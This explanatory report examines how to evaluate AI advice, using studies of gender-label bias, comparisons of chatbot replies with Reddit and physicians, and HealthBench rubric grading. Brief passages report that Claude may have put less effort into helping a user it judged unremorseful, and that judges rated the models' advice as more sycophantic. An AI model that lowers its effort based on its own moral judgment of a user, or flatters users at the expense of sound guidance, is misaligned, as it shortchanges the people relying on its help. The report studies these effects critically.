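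Choukhmane and colleagues took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The female label lowered the recommended share of savings in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points. The recommended share was a further 0.96 points lower for prompts written by women, whichever label they carried. The researchers think the effect of the label could reflect stereotypes in the training data or an inference about the risks that women face. Similar labels for race made almost no difference.

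This effect is too small for an informal test to detect. When the researchers sent identical prompts five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, twelve times the effect of the label. With that much variation, a tester would need about 2,300 replies with each label to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If someone tried each label once and saw a difference of five points, it would almost certainly be due to chance.

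The label result is also easy to overstate. Simulated people who used women's prompts had $60,000 less wealth at age 60 than those who used men's, and Vereckey attributes a third of this gap to the model treating the same prompt differently. However, the experiment with labels measured advice in a single year, and the researchers warn that it does not show how much each cause contributed to the lifetime gap.

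*Does your AI perform badly* (2026), a much smaller experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, found what looked like a larger effect. A former trial lawyer opened five separate chats with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. In each chat, the user said he had received an 18-month sentence for seriously assaulting his wife. The rest of the message varied between chats, from deep remorse to "honestly can't say I regret it". After Claude's first reply, the user always asked for the same letter, telling the court that he couldn't attend on 30 May because of a dental appointment.

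The lawyer thinks the only correct response is to refuse, because the letter would make the user look bad and missing the hearing could lead to his arrest. Claude gave all five users the main warnings. It did not write the letter for the two remorseful users, and it gave the most remorseful one the most help finding a better solution. It wrote the letter for both unremorseful users, and it gave the less remorseful one a worse letter.

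Remorse has no bearing on whether a court will accept a dental appointment as an excuse, so it is a good detail to vary. But the lawyer admits to running each wording only once. If Claude had given letters to two of the four users at random, both would have gone to the two unremorseful users one time in six. The lawyer also knew which users were remorseful when judging the warmth of the replies. Other models seemed to show much the same pattern, but the post has no scorecard for them.

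Even if the pattern is real, its cause is uncertain. Claude may have tried less hard for someone it had judged to be a bad person, or it may have given a stubborn user what he asked for. The lawyer considers both possibilities and asks for help with a proper experiment.

### Three wordings, five runs

A user can separate these two kinds of variation by repeating each of several wordings. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot how many months of living costs she should save before she resigns. She includes the same paragraph about her finances each time, but changes the opening sentence. Wording A has no opening sentence, B begins "I can't face many more Mondays", and C begins "I have never been without a wage". She runs each wording five times in fresh chats. These invented figures are the number of months in each reply:

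| Wording | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no opening | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| B: "many more Mondays" | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C: "never been without a wage" | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The numbers within a row come from the same prompt, so they differ only by chance. Their standard deviation, combined across the three rows, is about 0.8 months. Averaging five runs reduces the variation due to chance to about 0.4 months. The three averages have a standard deviation of 2 months, five times as much, so the wording is clearly changing the advice.

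If Ruth had tried each wording once, she might have got 7, 5 and 7 months and concluded that A and C lead to the same advice. Running only wording A, even a hundred times, would have made her very sure of the six-month answer, but she would not have learned that adding one sentence could change it to four or eight.

If the replies had instead ranged from 3 to 9 in every row, with all three averages close to 6, Ruth could have ignored the wording, but she should not have relied on any single reply. She could have run the prompt several times and averaged the replies, or asked the chatbot what it had assumed in each case.

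Averaging her results to six months would hide the difference between the answers. She needs to decide whether the opening sentences ought to change the advice. If her job is making her ill, leaving sooner with less money may be wise, and B includes a relevant fact that A leaves out. If she was only in a bad mood when she wrote them, the four-month answer is a response to her mood. Ideally, she should decide this before seeing the replies, because afterwards she will be tempted to find a reason for whichever number she prefers.

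Ruth could also have divided her 15 requests differently. If she wanted to estimate the average advice across all the ways she might word the question, 15 wordings with one run each would be about twice as precise as three wordings with five runs each. This is because wording affects the advice more than chance does in this example. But with only one run per wording, she couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance. Seven wordings with two runs each would be a reasonable compromise.

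## AI advice compared with advice from Reddit

De Silva's claim that AI gives better financial advice than friends and relatives is hard to test because friends mostly advise each other in private. On Reddit, a site of discussion forums, strangers give each other advice publicly and readers vote the replies up or down. Since 2020, researchers have compared language models' advice with the best-rated replies. The models did much worse at first, but by 2025 they were outperforming the human replies.

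### Two hundred problems in 2020

In *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) collected 200 popular requests for help posted in late October and early November 2020, on subjects such as relationships, the law and computer trouble. For each request, three workers on Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, read the top-voted comment and a model's advice without knowing which was which. Each worker chose the more helpful one, and the majority decided the winner. A model as helpful as the top commenters would have won half the time.

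| Source of the advice | Preferred to the top comment |
|---|---|
| Second-highest Reddit comment | 41% |
| T5, trained on 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice | 14.5% |
| Grover, a smaller model | 4.5% |
| GPT-3 | 4% |
| Top comment on the most similar old request | 4% |
| Stock phrases | 2.5% |

T5 did best of the models tested. Newer models have long since replaced all of them. GPT-3 did little better than a program that put together stock phrases such as "I'd suggest getting a lawyer immediately." In an earlier round, with requests from February 2020, T5 won 9% of the time. Its higher rate in the later round doesn't show that it improved, because the margins of error overlap and the researchers chose the workers more strictly in the earlier round.

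The second-highest comment shows how another good human reply does under the same procedure. Workers preferred the top comment to it 59% of the time, but it still did far better than T5. The workers therefore agreed with Reddit's voters only somewhat more often than chance, though the top two comments were probably close in quality.

GPT-3 did worse than people who had read its published poems and dialogues might have expected. Much of the bad advice was fluent, and its faults showed only when a reader compared it with the request. Poems don't have this problem, because there is no request to misread. In one example, a manager in New Jersey had to stay on the premises for a whole shift, and the employer had banned eating in the building because of covid. T5 produced a question about whether there was a reason the manager couldn't leave the property, which the manager had already given. GPT-3's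 reply referred to a restaurant that did not appear in the request. Either reply could have passed for sensible in a screenshot that left out the request.

Unlike the models' replies, Reddit's top comment also explained that New Jersey does not require employers to give adult workers any meal breaks.

Selecting only the best replies would also have hidden T5's failures. A fan who tried T5 on 20 such requests would have had a 96% chance of getting at least one reply that beat the top comment.

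GPT-3 might have done better than 4% with a better prompt. Branwen made the same argument about other failures. The researchers could not train GPT-3 on Reddit advice, as they had trained T5, and the requests were too long to leave room for examples in the prompt. Instead, they laid out each request as a quotation from a Reddit page and had GPT-3 continue it under the name of a user who had once won an award for fashion advice.

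### ChatGPT and the physicians

ChatGPT clearly outperformed physicians on Reddit in one study of medical questions. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a forum whose moderators check the credentials of health professionals who answer. They took a physician's reply to each question and put the same question to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, long since replaced) on 22 and 23 December 2022. Three licensed health professionals compared each pair of replies without knowing who had written them. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

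The physicians' replies averaged 52 words, and ChatGPT's averaged 211. A separate analysis of the physicians' longer replies tested how much this difference mattered. ChatGPT's reply was preferred in 71.4% of comparisons with the longer half of the physicians' replies and in 62.0% of comparisons with the longest quarter.

These figures still don't show whose replies would have been preferred at equal length. The longest quarter of physicians' replies started at about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. The fall from 78.6% to 62.0% also isn't necessarily due to length alone, since physicians who wrote more may have thought harder about the question.

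In one published example, someone who had run into a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor about a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and told the person to rush to an emergency room if any appeared. The three judges rated the quality of information higher in this reply than in ChatGPT's (an average of 4.67 against 4.33 out of 5), but they all preferred ChatGPT's reply overall. ChatGPT's reply scored twice as high for empathy, which may explain their preference.

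The other question was about a cough that had lasted for weeks. ChatGPT suggested fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a health professional. The physician's reply was much shorter but more specific, mentioning a decongestant and the possibility of mild asthma. Two of the three judges preferred the physician's reply.

The judges were also co-authors of the study, and they did not assess the replies' accuracy separately. The researchers did not ask any patients. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) came closer to the patient's view by having 1,454 US adults imagine that they had asked one of 65 questions from that study. They also rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic, by 3.25 to 2.60 on a five-point scale.

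The researchers also told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply. Readers scored ChatGPT's replies higher under either label, but they gave both kinds of reply higher scores when they thought a physician was the author. The size of the labelling effect is uncertain because the researchers excluded readers who misremembered the label, and the groups told "physician" ended up about twice as large as the groups told "chatbot".

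Ruben and colleagues also had assistants rate features of the replies without telling them that a chatbot was involved. The physicians' replies seemed much more hurried than ChatGPT's, which is understandable because the physicians were volunteers answering strangers online.

### A baseline with more time

Physicians who answer questions as part of their job make a stronger baseline. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used 70 questions that health professionals, nearly all of them physicians, sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in 2023. Physicians and pharmacists at the centre draft each reply, and a senior physician must approve it. The researchers gave ChatGPT, still running on GPT-3.5, the same questions and used a quality scale like the one in the r/AskDocs study.

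All three evaluators preferred the physicians' replies, without knowing who had written them. They also found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's replies. Length can't explain this result, because the physicians' replies were shorter, with a median of 77 words against 186 for ChatGPT's.

The questions changed along with the baseline. They came from professionals, were in German, and mostly concerned drug treatment for a particular patient, which is harder than reassuring someone who has swallowed a toothpick. The evaluators were again co-authors. But the two results together show that "ChatGPT gives better answers than physicians" means little unless we know which physicians, and what they were doing when they answered.

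More recent models have also outperformed the volunteers. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, assessors rated replies to health questions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Reddit users whose accounts identified them as physicians. The Reddit replies received more negative ratings than the models' replies in nine of ten areas, and did about as well in the tenth, references to sources. In nine areas, at least 45% of the ratings for the Reddit replies were negative, so a model could do better than the Reddit users without being very good.

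### Teachers and coaches as judges

*When AI Gives Advice*, from December 2025, returned to everyday problems. Its researchers took the most popular requests for advice posted between April 2022 and April 2024 on r/getdisciplined, a forum with over two million members who want to build better habits. They removed sensitive requests and drew 50 of the rest at random. They paired each request with four replies: the top-voted comment, another comment with more votes than about 90% of those in the thread, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5, both since replaced.

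The paper calls its 210 judges experts but adds that they "may not technically be". They were recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and said they worked as teachers, therapists, personal trainers, career coaches, human resources staff or in similar jobs. Such work involves advising people, so their opinions are worth more than those of random strangers. But teaching maths, for example, doesn't necessarily make someone an expert on why a 31-year-old can't get out of bed.

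The judges also worked fast. In the first study, each of the 161 judges read two requests and eight replies, rated every reply on six statements, suggested an improvement to it, and ranked the four replies to each request twice. The median time was about 21 minutes, or less than three minutes per reply. That is long enough to form a considered first impression, but not to work out how a plan might fail after a few weeks.

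The judges rated both models' advice above both Reddit comments. They thought it was more likely to be effective, clearer and more thorough, more supportive, and better suited to the person, and they were more willing to ask the same source again. The models' lead grew when the judges ranked the replies by how much they would benefit the person over several months. The models did worse only on sycophancy, where the judges agreed more strongly that the models' replies aimed to please the person at the expense of objective guidance.

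At the end, the researchers showed the judges all the replies again and asked which ones AI had written. The judges picked the models' replies far more often than the human ones, although they wrongly picked about one human comment in five. The blinding was therefore imperfect, but this may not have affected the ratings much, because nobody had mentioned AI until the judges had finished rating.

### Did GPT-4o beat GPT-5?

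According to the paper's summary, GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. The researchers take this as a sign that better scores on general benchmarks don't necessarily mean better advice. This would be an important finding, since GPT-5 was newer and scored higher on such benchmarks, but the evidence is weaker than the summary suggests.

GPT-4o's advice had a slight lead over Reddit's on the six statements, but the two were nearly tied in the overall ranking. GPT-4o ranked higher for long-term benefit, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The study made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so we should expect a few gaps of that size by chance.

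The researchers also ran GPT-5 with its verbosity set to low, while the configuration they list for GPT-4o includes no such setting. If this made GPT-5's replies shorter, length could explain some or all of GPT-4o's lead. Running GPT-5 again at a higher verbosity would have tested this.

### What revising the advice changed

The comparison with Reddit did not control for length either. The researchers told both models to write succinctly, like a typical Reddit user, and to avoid bullet points. But on the 25 requests for which they counted words, GPT-4o averaged 191 words and the top comments averaged 113.

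One of these requests came from a 31-year-old man with no job and few friends, who was fit and wished he could make a difference in people's lives. The top comment was 22 words long and suggested that he become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o wrote an encouraging opening and five numbered steps with bold headings, covering small goals, new interests, a routine, old friends and professional help. Its second step included personal training. The comment draws on both his fitness and his wish to help people, while most of GPT-4o's steps would suit almost anyone. But a 22-word comment can hardly satisfy one of the six statements, that the reply "thoroughly addresses the problem".

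A second study, with the other 49 judges, asked whether revision could improve the advice. GPT-5 revised the top comment and GPT-4o's reply to each of the 25 requests in two ways. In one, it looked for gaps itself and filled them. In the other, it made only the changes that judges in the first study had suggested. The new judges ranked the four versions:

| Version | Best overall | Best in the long term |
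|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment, GPT-5's own changes | 1st | 3rd |
| GPT-4o's reply, GPT-5's own changes | 2nd | 1st |
| GPT-4o's reply, judges' changes | 3rd | 2nd |
| Reddit comment, judges' changes | 4th | 4th |

GPT-5 changed the human comments more than the researchers suggest when they conclude that AI can unobtrusively "polish" human advice until it competes with AI advice. They had told GPT-5 to make minimal edits and keep to the original length, but when it chose its own changes, the comments grew from an average of 113 words to 317. The 22-word comment grew to about 150 words and now included a first-aid certificate, a free workout in the park, a weekly review and a crisis line. On average, GPT-5 must have written at least 200 of the 317 words, so the version that ranked first was human advice mainly in the sense that it began as a human comment.

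The comments that GPT-5 revised to follow the judges' suggestions averaged 120 words and came last in both rankings. A longer version, revised from the same comments, ranked higher. The judges may have been rewarding its length, or they may have valued its additional advice, some of which may have been good. The study can't separate these explanations because the longer version had both more words and more recommendations.

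Revising GPT-4o's replies made them less sycophantic but otherwise barely changed their ratings. The order in the table is weak evidence because there were so few judges and requests. The top position also changed with the question, and most users probably care most about the question on the long term.

### What a top-voted comment represents

Votes on Reddit carry some information about the quality of advice. Thousands of people may have had the chance to write something better than the top-voted comment, and in *When AI Gives Advice*, the judges rated the top comment above the other Reddit comment on every quality. But voters may also reward a joke, a story they recognise or a comment that appeared before the others, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that more than helpfulness affects the score. They left out comments with fewer than 32 words and punctuation marks in total, which would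 have excluded the one about becoming a fitness instructor. Commenters on some forums are also quick to argue, which matters most in studies of flattery.

Reddit also offers more than a single comment. The 31-year-old man could read every reply, see commenters correct each other, and answer their questions. The studies compared a model's standalone reply with the most popular comment, taken out of its thread, which is easier to beat than the whole discussion.

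The model may also have been trained on the discussion. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so they could include many of the requests from r/getdisciplined and their top comments. Even without reciting a comment, the model could benefit by giving the same suggestion in better prose. TuringAdvice avoided this problem by using requests no more than two weeks old.

*When AI Gives Advice* repeated its comparison on 20 requests from November 2025, and GPT-4o won again. For example, it averaged 5.98 out of 7 for likely effectiveness, against 4.73 for the top comment. Prior exposure is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its success. But the judges this time were three of the researchers, and because the posts were so recent, some of the "human" commenters could have been pasting in a chatbot's reply.

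None of the judges had the problem they were reading about. They could tell whether advice fit the request as written, but only the man who asked knew whether he had already tried personal training and hated it. Zellers and colleagues thought the ideal test would be to post a model's advice on Reddit and see how people received it, but they decided against it because someone in trouble might have trusted the advice and come to harm.

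People who seek advice may also want something that outside judges don't reward. *When AI Gives Advice* surveyed 148 students about what kind of chatbot they would choose for a personal problem. Few chose one that acted like a coach, although the models' strength had been structured, coach-like guidance.

### Controlling length and polish

The simplest way to control the length of a model's reply is to specify it in the prompt. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) told ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply in each of ten exchanges between patients and health professionals. The tester still has to count the words afterwards, since GPT-5's replies were nearly three times as long as the Reddit comments despite its instructions.

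Matching length in this way can be unfair to the model. If its advice wins because it contains four useful suggestions where a hurried volunteer's contains one, a 50-word limit removes a real advantage. Human advisers are also brief outside forums. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), live human advisers wrote 64.5 words per conversation and the AI wrote 525.

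A tester could instead pay people to write 200 words, to match the length of the model's answers. This would show what people can do when they try and would probably produce a stronger baseline. But it would no longer show what advice someone gets for free by posting on Reddit.

Polish needs a separate control, because texts of the same length can differ in tone, spelling and layout. An editor could rewrite the human advice in the chatbot's style without adding any recommendations. Suppose judges prefer the chatbot's reply to the original human advice 80% of the time, but prefer it to the edited version only 55% of the time. Most of the chatbot's lead would then have come from presentation. The second study in *When AI Gives Advice* used a similar approach, but when GPT-5 made its own changes, it added recommendations as well as polish.

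Readers can also remove the presentation and compare only the recommendations. Ruth's chatbot told her in four hundred words to save enough for six months, ask for different duties and decide in the spring. Suppose her brother's two lines were "Not till you've got six months' money. Ask for other work first." He would have given her two of the three recommendations, and if she read the lists side by side, she might find him nearly as good an adviser as the chatbot.

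That comparison would also leave out some of what made the advice useful. The chatbot's reply may have explained why six months was enough, or been kind when Ruth's brother was not, and either could affect whether she started saving. Length and polish are confounds if the tester wants to know which adviser has the better ideas, but they are part of what Ruth is choosing if the tester wants to know which reply she would rather receive. A tester with enough judges could run the comparison both ways and report the two results separately.

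## HealthBench: grading health advice against written criteria

The judges who compared chatbots' advice with Reddit's mostly gave broad ratings, so it is hard to tell how much a reply's length, tone or substance swayed them. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians instead wrote a rubric for each question, listing what a good reply should contain and what it should avoid. A judge model then checks replies against the rubric, one item at a time.

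### From a conversation to a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, in 49 languages. Each ends with a message from a patient or health professional, which the model has to answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced the conversations by generating them synthetically and by having people try to make models fail, and it selected them for difficulty. Like the audit of 250 health answers, the test therefore can't show how often chatbots give good answers to the questions people usually ask.

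OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 different criteria, some of which apply to many conversations. TechRound's *What Is OpenAI HealthBench* explains that a criterion can be worth up to 10 points, or carry a penalty if the reply misleads the user.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a public version of the test, works through an example. (It was apparently made up for the guide, since some of its labels don't match the real test's.) A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. She asks what she should know. The rubric has six criteria:

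| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | +7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 |
| Recommends consulting a professional about doses | +4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 |

The model's reply explains that tablets are not always enough to control blood sugar. It lists the symptoms of low blood sugar, mentions that modern insulin pens have very fine needles, and tells her not to change her dose without consulting her doctor. The judge model receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. It repeats this for each of the other criteria. Here it finds that the reply meets the first four and commits neither fault. The score is

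points earned, less penalties ÷ total positive points = 22 ÷ 22 = 1

A reply that covered the same material but invented a blood-test result would lose 8 points and score 14 ÷ 22, or 0.64. It would still outscore a brief, accurate reply that only reassured her about needles and sent her back to her doctor, which would get 10 ÷ 22, or 0.45.

A model's overall score is its average score across all conversations. A single conversation can score below zero, but the guide's version of the test limits the average to a range of 0 to 1.

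### Checking the judge against physicians

HealthBench has 48,562 distinct criteria, and some are used more than once, so grading one model once takes more than 48,562 decisions. A physician who spent half a minute on each would need over 400 hours. OpenAI instead used GPT-4.1, which it has since replaced, as the grader, and compared its decisions with 60,896 physicians' judgments of whether a reply met a criterion.

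OpenAI scored the judge using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising criteria that a reply meets and criteria that it misses. Counting how often the judge was right would have been misleading, because the physicians decided that the criterion had been met 77% of the time. A judge that always answered "met" would have been right that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

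GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. Physicians compared with each other in the same way scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. A summary of *HealthBench* puts GPT-4.1 between the 51st and 88th percentile of physicians, again depending on the theme, so by this standard it was at least as good a judge as a typical physician.

That standard is not very high, because the physicians often disagreed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the same judgments and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had only two graders, so when they disagreed there was usually no majority to show who was right.

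Differences in leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' judgments, so a few unusually strict physicians do not explain the disagreement. Most of the remaining variation depended on the particular case. Some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much such inconsistency contributed.

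The comparison also covered only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations, so it doesn't directly test GPT-4.1 on the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations. Even when GPT-4.1 applies a criterion correctly, the criterion itself may be badly chosen.

### Physicians' own answers

OpenAI also had physicians write answers, either alone or with models' answers to improve.

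| Who wrote the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 0.13 |
| Physicians with answers from September 2024 models | 0.31 |
| Physicians with answers from April 2025 models | 0.48 |
| April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's caution that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions, which may help explain the low score of 0.13. The volunteers' answers on r/AskDocs averaged 52 words. A physician who wrote that briefly about insulin might cover the most urgent point and miss most of the others on the list.

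The comparison with drafts is more informative, because the physicians started from the model's text and did not have to write a long answer themselves. They improved the older models' answers but not the newer models'. The newer answers may have left little to add, but the physicians may also have trusted the drafts too much, or made changes that earned no credit under the rubric, such as cutting a paragraph of unnecessary advice.

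Many critics worry that rubrics reward thoroughness over judgment, and some evidence supports this. Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria, compared with 33% for accuracy. BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI Introduces Open Benchmark to Assess AI Performance in Realistic Healthcare Scenarios* reports that, of the five qualities the criteria cover, completeness was the most closely related to the overall score. In the insulin example, an extra paragraph that earned 6 points would raise the score even if it lost 2 for making the reply too complex.

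However, thoroughness matters in medicine. Illingworth faulted the chatbots he tested in October 2026 for what they left out, and a patient who doesn't know the warning signs of low blood sugar can't ask about them. Physicians also gave more points to the more important criteria, and 7% of the conversations specifically test whether a reply gives the right amount of detail. A tester could measure how much padding helps by having an editor add relevant but unimportant advice to a set of good replies, then grading both versions. If the longer versions scored much higher, the rubrics would be rewarding length.

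### The worst of sixteen replies

An average can hide occasional bad replies, so OpenAI also measured the worst of *k*. The tester asks a model each question *k* times, grades every reply and keeps the lowest score for each question. The average of these lowest scores shows how good the worst of *k* replies typically is.

OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original results, averaged 0.60. When only the worst of 16 replies to each question counted, its score fell to about 0.40. A demonstration usually shows the best reply instead. If the scores for each question followed a bell curve, the best of 16 would average about 0.80.

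| Replies to each question | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Only the average score and the worst of 16 come from OpenAI's results. The other figures are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.11, the value that would produce the reported drop from the average to the worst of 16. Real scores can't go above 1, so the figures for the best reply may be somewhat too high.

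Each user normally sees one reply, so most people would not see the worst of 16. But according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If each asked one question, over 14 million would get a reply in the worst sixteenth.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, takes the fall as a sign of dangerous weaknesses in high-stakes situations. That may be right, but the fall does not show that those replies were dangerous, because a reply can score 0.40 either for recommending something harmful or for leaving out several useful details. Some of the fall may also come from the judge model. The lowest of 16 scores is more likely than the others to be too harsh, just as the highest of several Arena scores is likely to be a lucky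 one.

### The same test with a different judge

Because OpenAI published the conversations, criteria and code, other people can run the test. Inspect Evals did so with GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, as the judge. The table compares Inspect Evals' results with the scores published in 2025. Newer models have since replaced all six models in the table.

| Model | Published in 2025 | Inspect Evals |
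|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 0.44 to 0.29. The change of judge is a likely reason, but Inspect Evals also used only 250 conversations for the last four models, and it had to use a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also tested GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, which scored no higher than o3. Either GPT-5.1 was no better at these questions, or GPT-4o mini was not a good enough judge to detect the improvement.

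The differences were larger for error rates. One version of HealthBench, Consensus, uses only the 34 criteria on which physicians had agreed. The published error rate on this version was 8% for both o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Inspect Evals found 20% and 19%, respectively. Readers who want to know how often a model makes serious mistakes should therefore check which judge was used to count them.

A judge model may also favour certain kinds of replies. This bias can affect its grading less when it checks whether a reply mentions low blood sugar than when it chooses between two replies, as Itzhak and colleagues had a model do with coding answers. But many criteria still require interpretation, such as whether an explanation is "overly complex". Grading more conversations would not correct a consistent preference for one model's style.

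### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests the kinds of help that clinicians want from a chatbot. It has 525 conversations, selected from 15,079 that clinicians had with models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the first scores, out of 100:

| Source of the answers | Score |
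|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and access to the web, and the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 beat them by only 4.4 points. On the original test, the April 2025 models beat physicians working alone by 36 points. The two tests use different questions, so the scores are not directly comparable. But the smaller gap fits the studies of ChatGPT and physicians, in which the model's lead depended heavily on how hard the physicians tried.

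According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians reviewed every example. The new test also penalizes length, which partly addresses the complaint about thoroughness.

In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (May 2026) reported a higher score of 62.7 for a system that passes each question through several steps, including searches of medical databases and a safety check. They work for TietAI, which built the system on Google's Gemini models. They call its 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians directional rather than decisive. If the ChatGPT for Clinicians score is as uncertain as theirs, the lead is little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

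Their other results show how much a score depends on testing choices unrelated to the quality of the advice. In 115 of the 525 conversations, the user asks a follow-up question. The usual testing software passed on only the last message, so the system might receive a request for a table without the earlier messages about its subject. Passing on the whole conversation raised the score by 5 points with one judge and 6 with another, more than the system's lead over OpenAI's product.

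The system's score also depended on the judge, with 65.9 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.7 from GPT-5.4. Gemini may give higher scores to replies from its own family of models, or it may simply give higher scores in general. Grading OpenAI's product with both judges would help to separate these explanations.

TietAI also developed its system on the same 525 conversations that produced its score. Its engineers identified the medical specialties where the system lost the most points, added specialised components for three of them, and kept testing new versions. The final score therefore probably overstates how well the system would do on new questions. Testing it on conversations the engineers had not seen would give a fairer result.

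The same concern applies to OpenAI, which wrote both tests, supplied the judge models and made the products that scored highest in its own results. The company replies that anyone can use the benchmark and that its models also rank first in outside evaluations, such as Stanford's MedHELM. In a small test by Inspect Evals in December 2025, two OpenAI models beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the judge was again an OpenAI model.

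Outsiders can check only what a company publishes. OpenAI says that before it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the replies safe and accurate, meaning about 28 did not get that rating. It also had a panel of physicians compare answers from GPT-5.5 Instant with answers by other physicians, and the panel preferred the model's. Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI had not published the results of that comparison for outside review.

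Companies can also make mistakes in their testing. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores it had reported for GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. Outsiders can rerun a public test and find errors like this, but they can't do the same with a private panel.

None of these scores show what a patient would do after reading the reply, because nobody in the test has to act on it.

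### Advice without a professional consensus

HealthBench depends on experts who can roughly agree on what a good reply contains. There is no equivalent group of experts for advice about a job or a marriage. Career coaches and relationship counsellors have relevant experience, but they may disagree about what their clients should value.

The medical results are slightly encouraging on this point. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases where medical knowledge itself was unsettled and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Perhaps they could agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty, even if they would have chosen different treatments. Counsellors might similarly agree that a chatbot should not diagnose a woman's husband from one paragraph, even if they disagree about whether she should leave him.

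But physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information that the user could have supplied. Questions about careers and relationships usually leave out a lot, including the other person's side of the story. Experts would therefore probably disagree about them more often, which would make it harder to show that a judge model was applying their standards correctly.

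People who agree completely about the criteria can still disagree about how many points each deserves. Suppose two of Ruth's friends write a rubric for advice about leaving her job. They choose the same three criteria, but one friend cares more about her security and the other about her health.

| Criterion | First friend's points | Second friend's points |
|---|---|---|
| Checks how long her savings would last | 8 | 3 |
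| Takes the job's effect on her health seriously | 3 | 8 |
| Suggests something she can do this month | 4 | 4 |

A reply that covers her savings and suggests a step for this month scores 12 ÷ 15, or 0.80, from the first friend and 7 ÷ 15, or 0.47, from the second. A reply that covers her health and suggests the same step scores 0.47 from the first and 0.80 from the second. Even if a judge model applied both rubrics perfectly, the friends would still disagree about which reply was better. Averaging their scores would make the replies look equally good and hide the choice Ruth has to make.

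A shared rubric is more useful for faults that almost everyone would recognise. Both friends would probably deduct points from a reply that invented facts about Ruth, got her notice period wrong or ignored a mention of suicide. HealthBench Consensus similarly keeps only criteria that physicians agreed on. Even safety rules can be controversial, though, as Cahyono and Subramanian's rubric showed with advice on abusive relationships.

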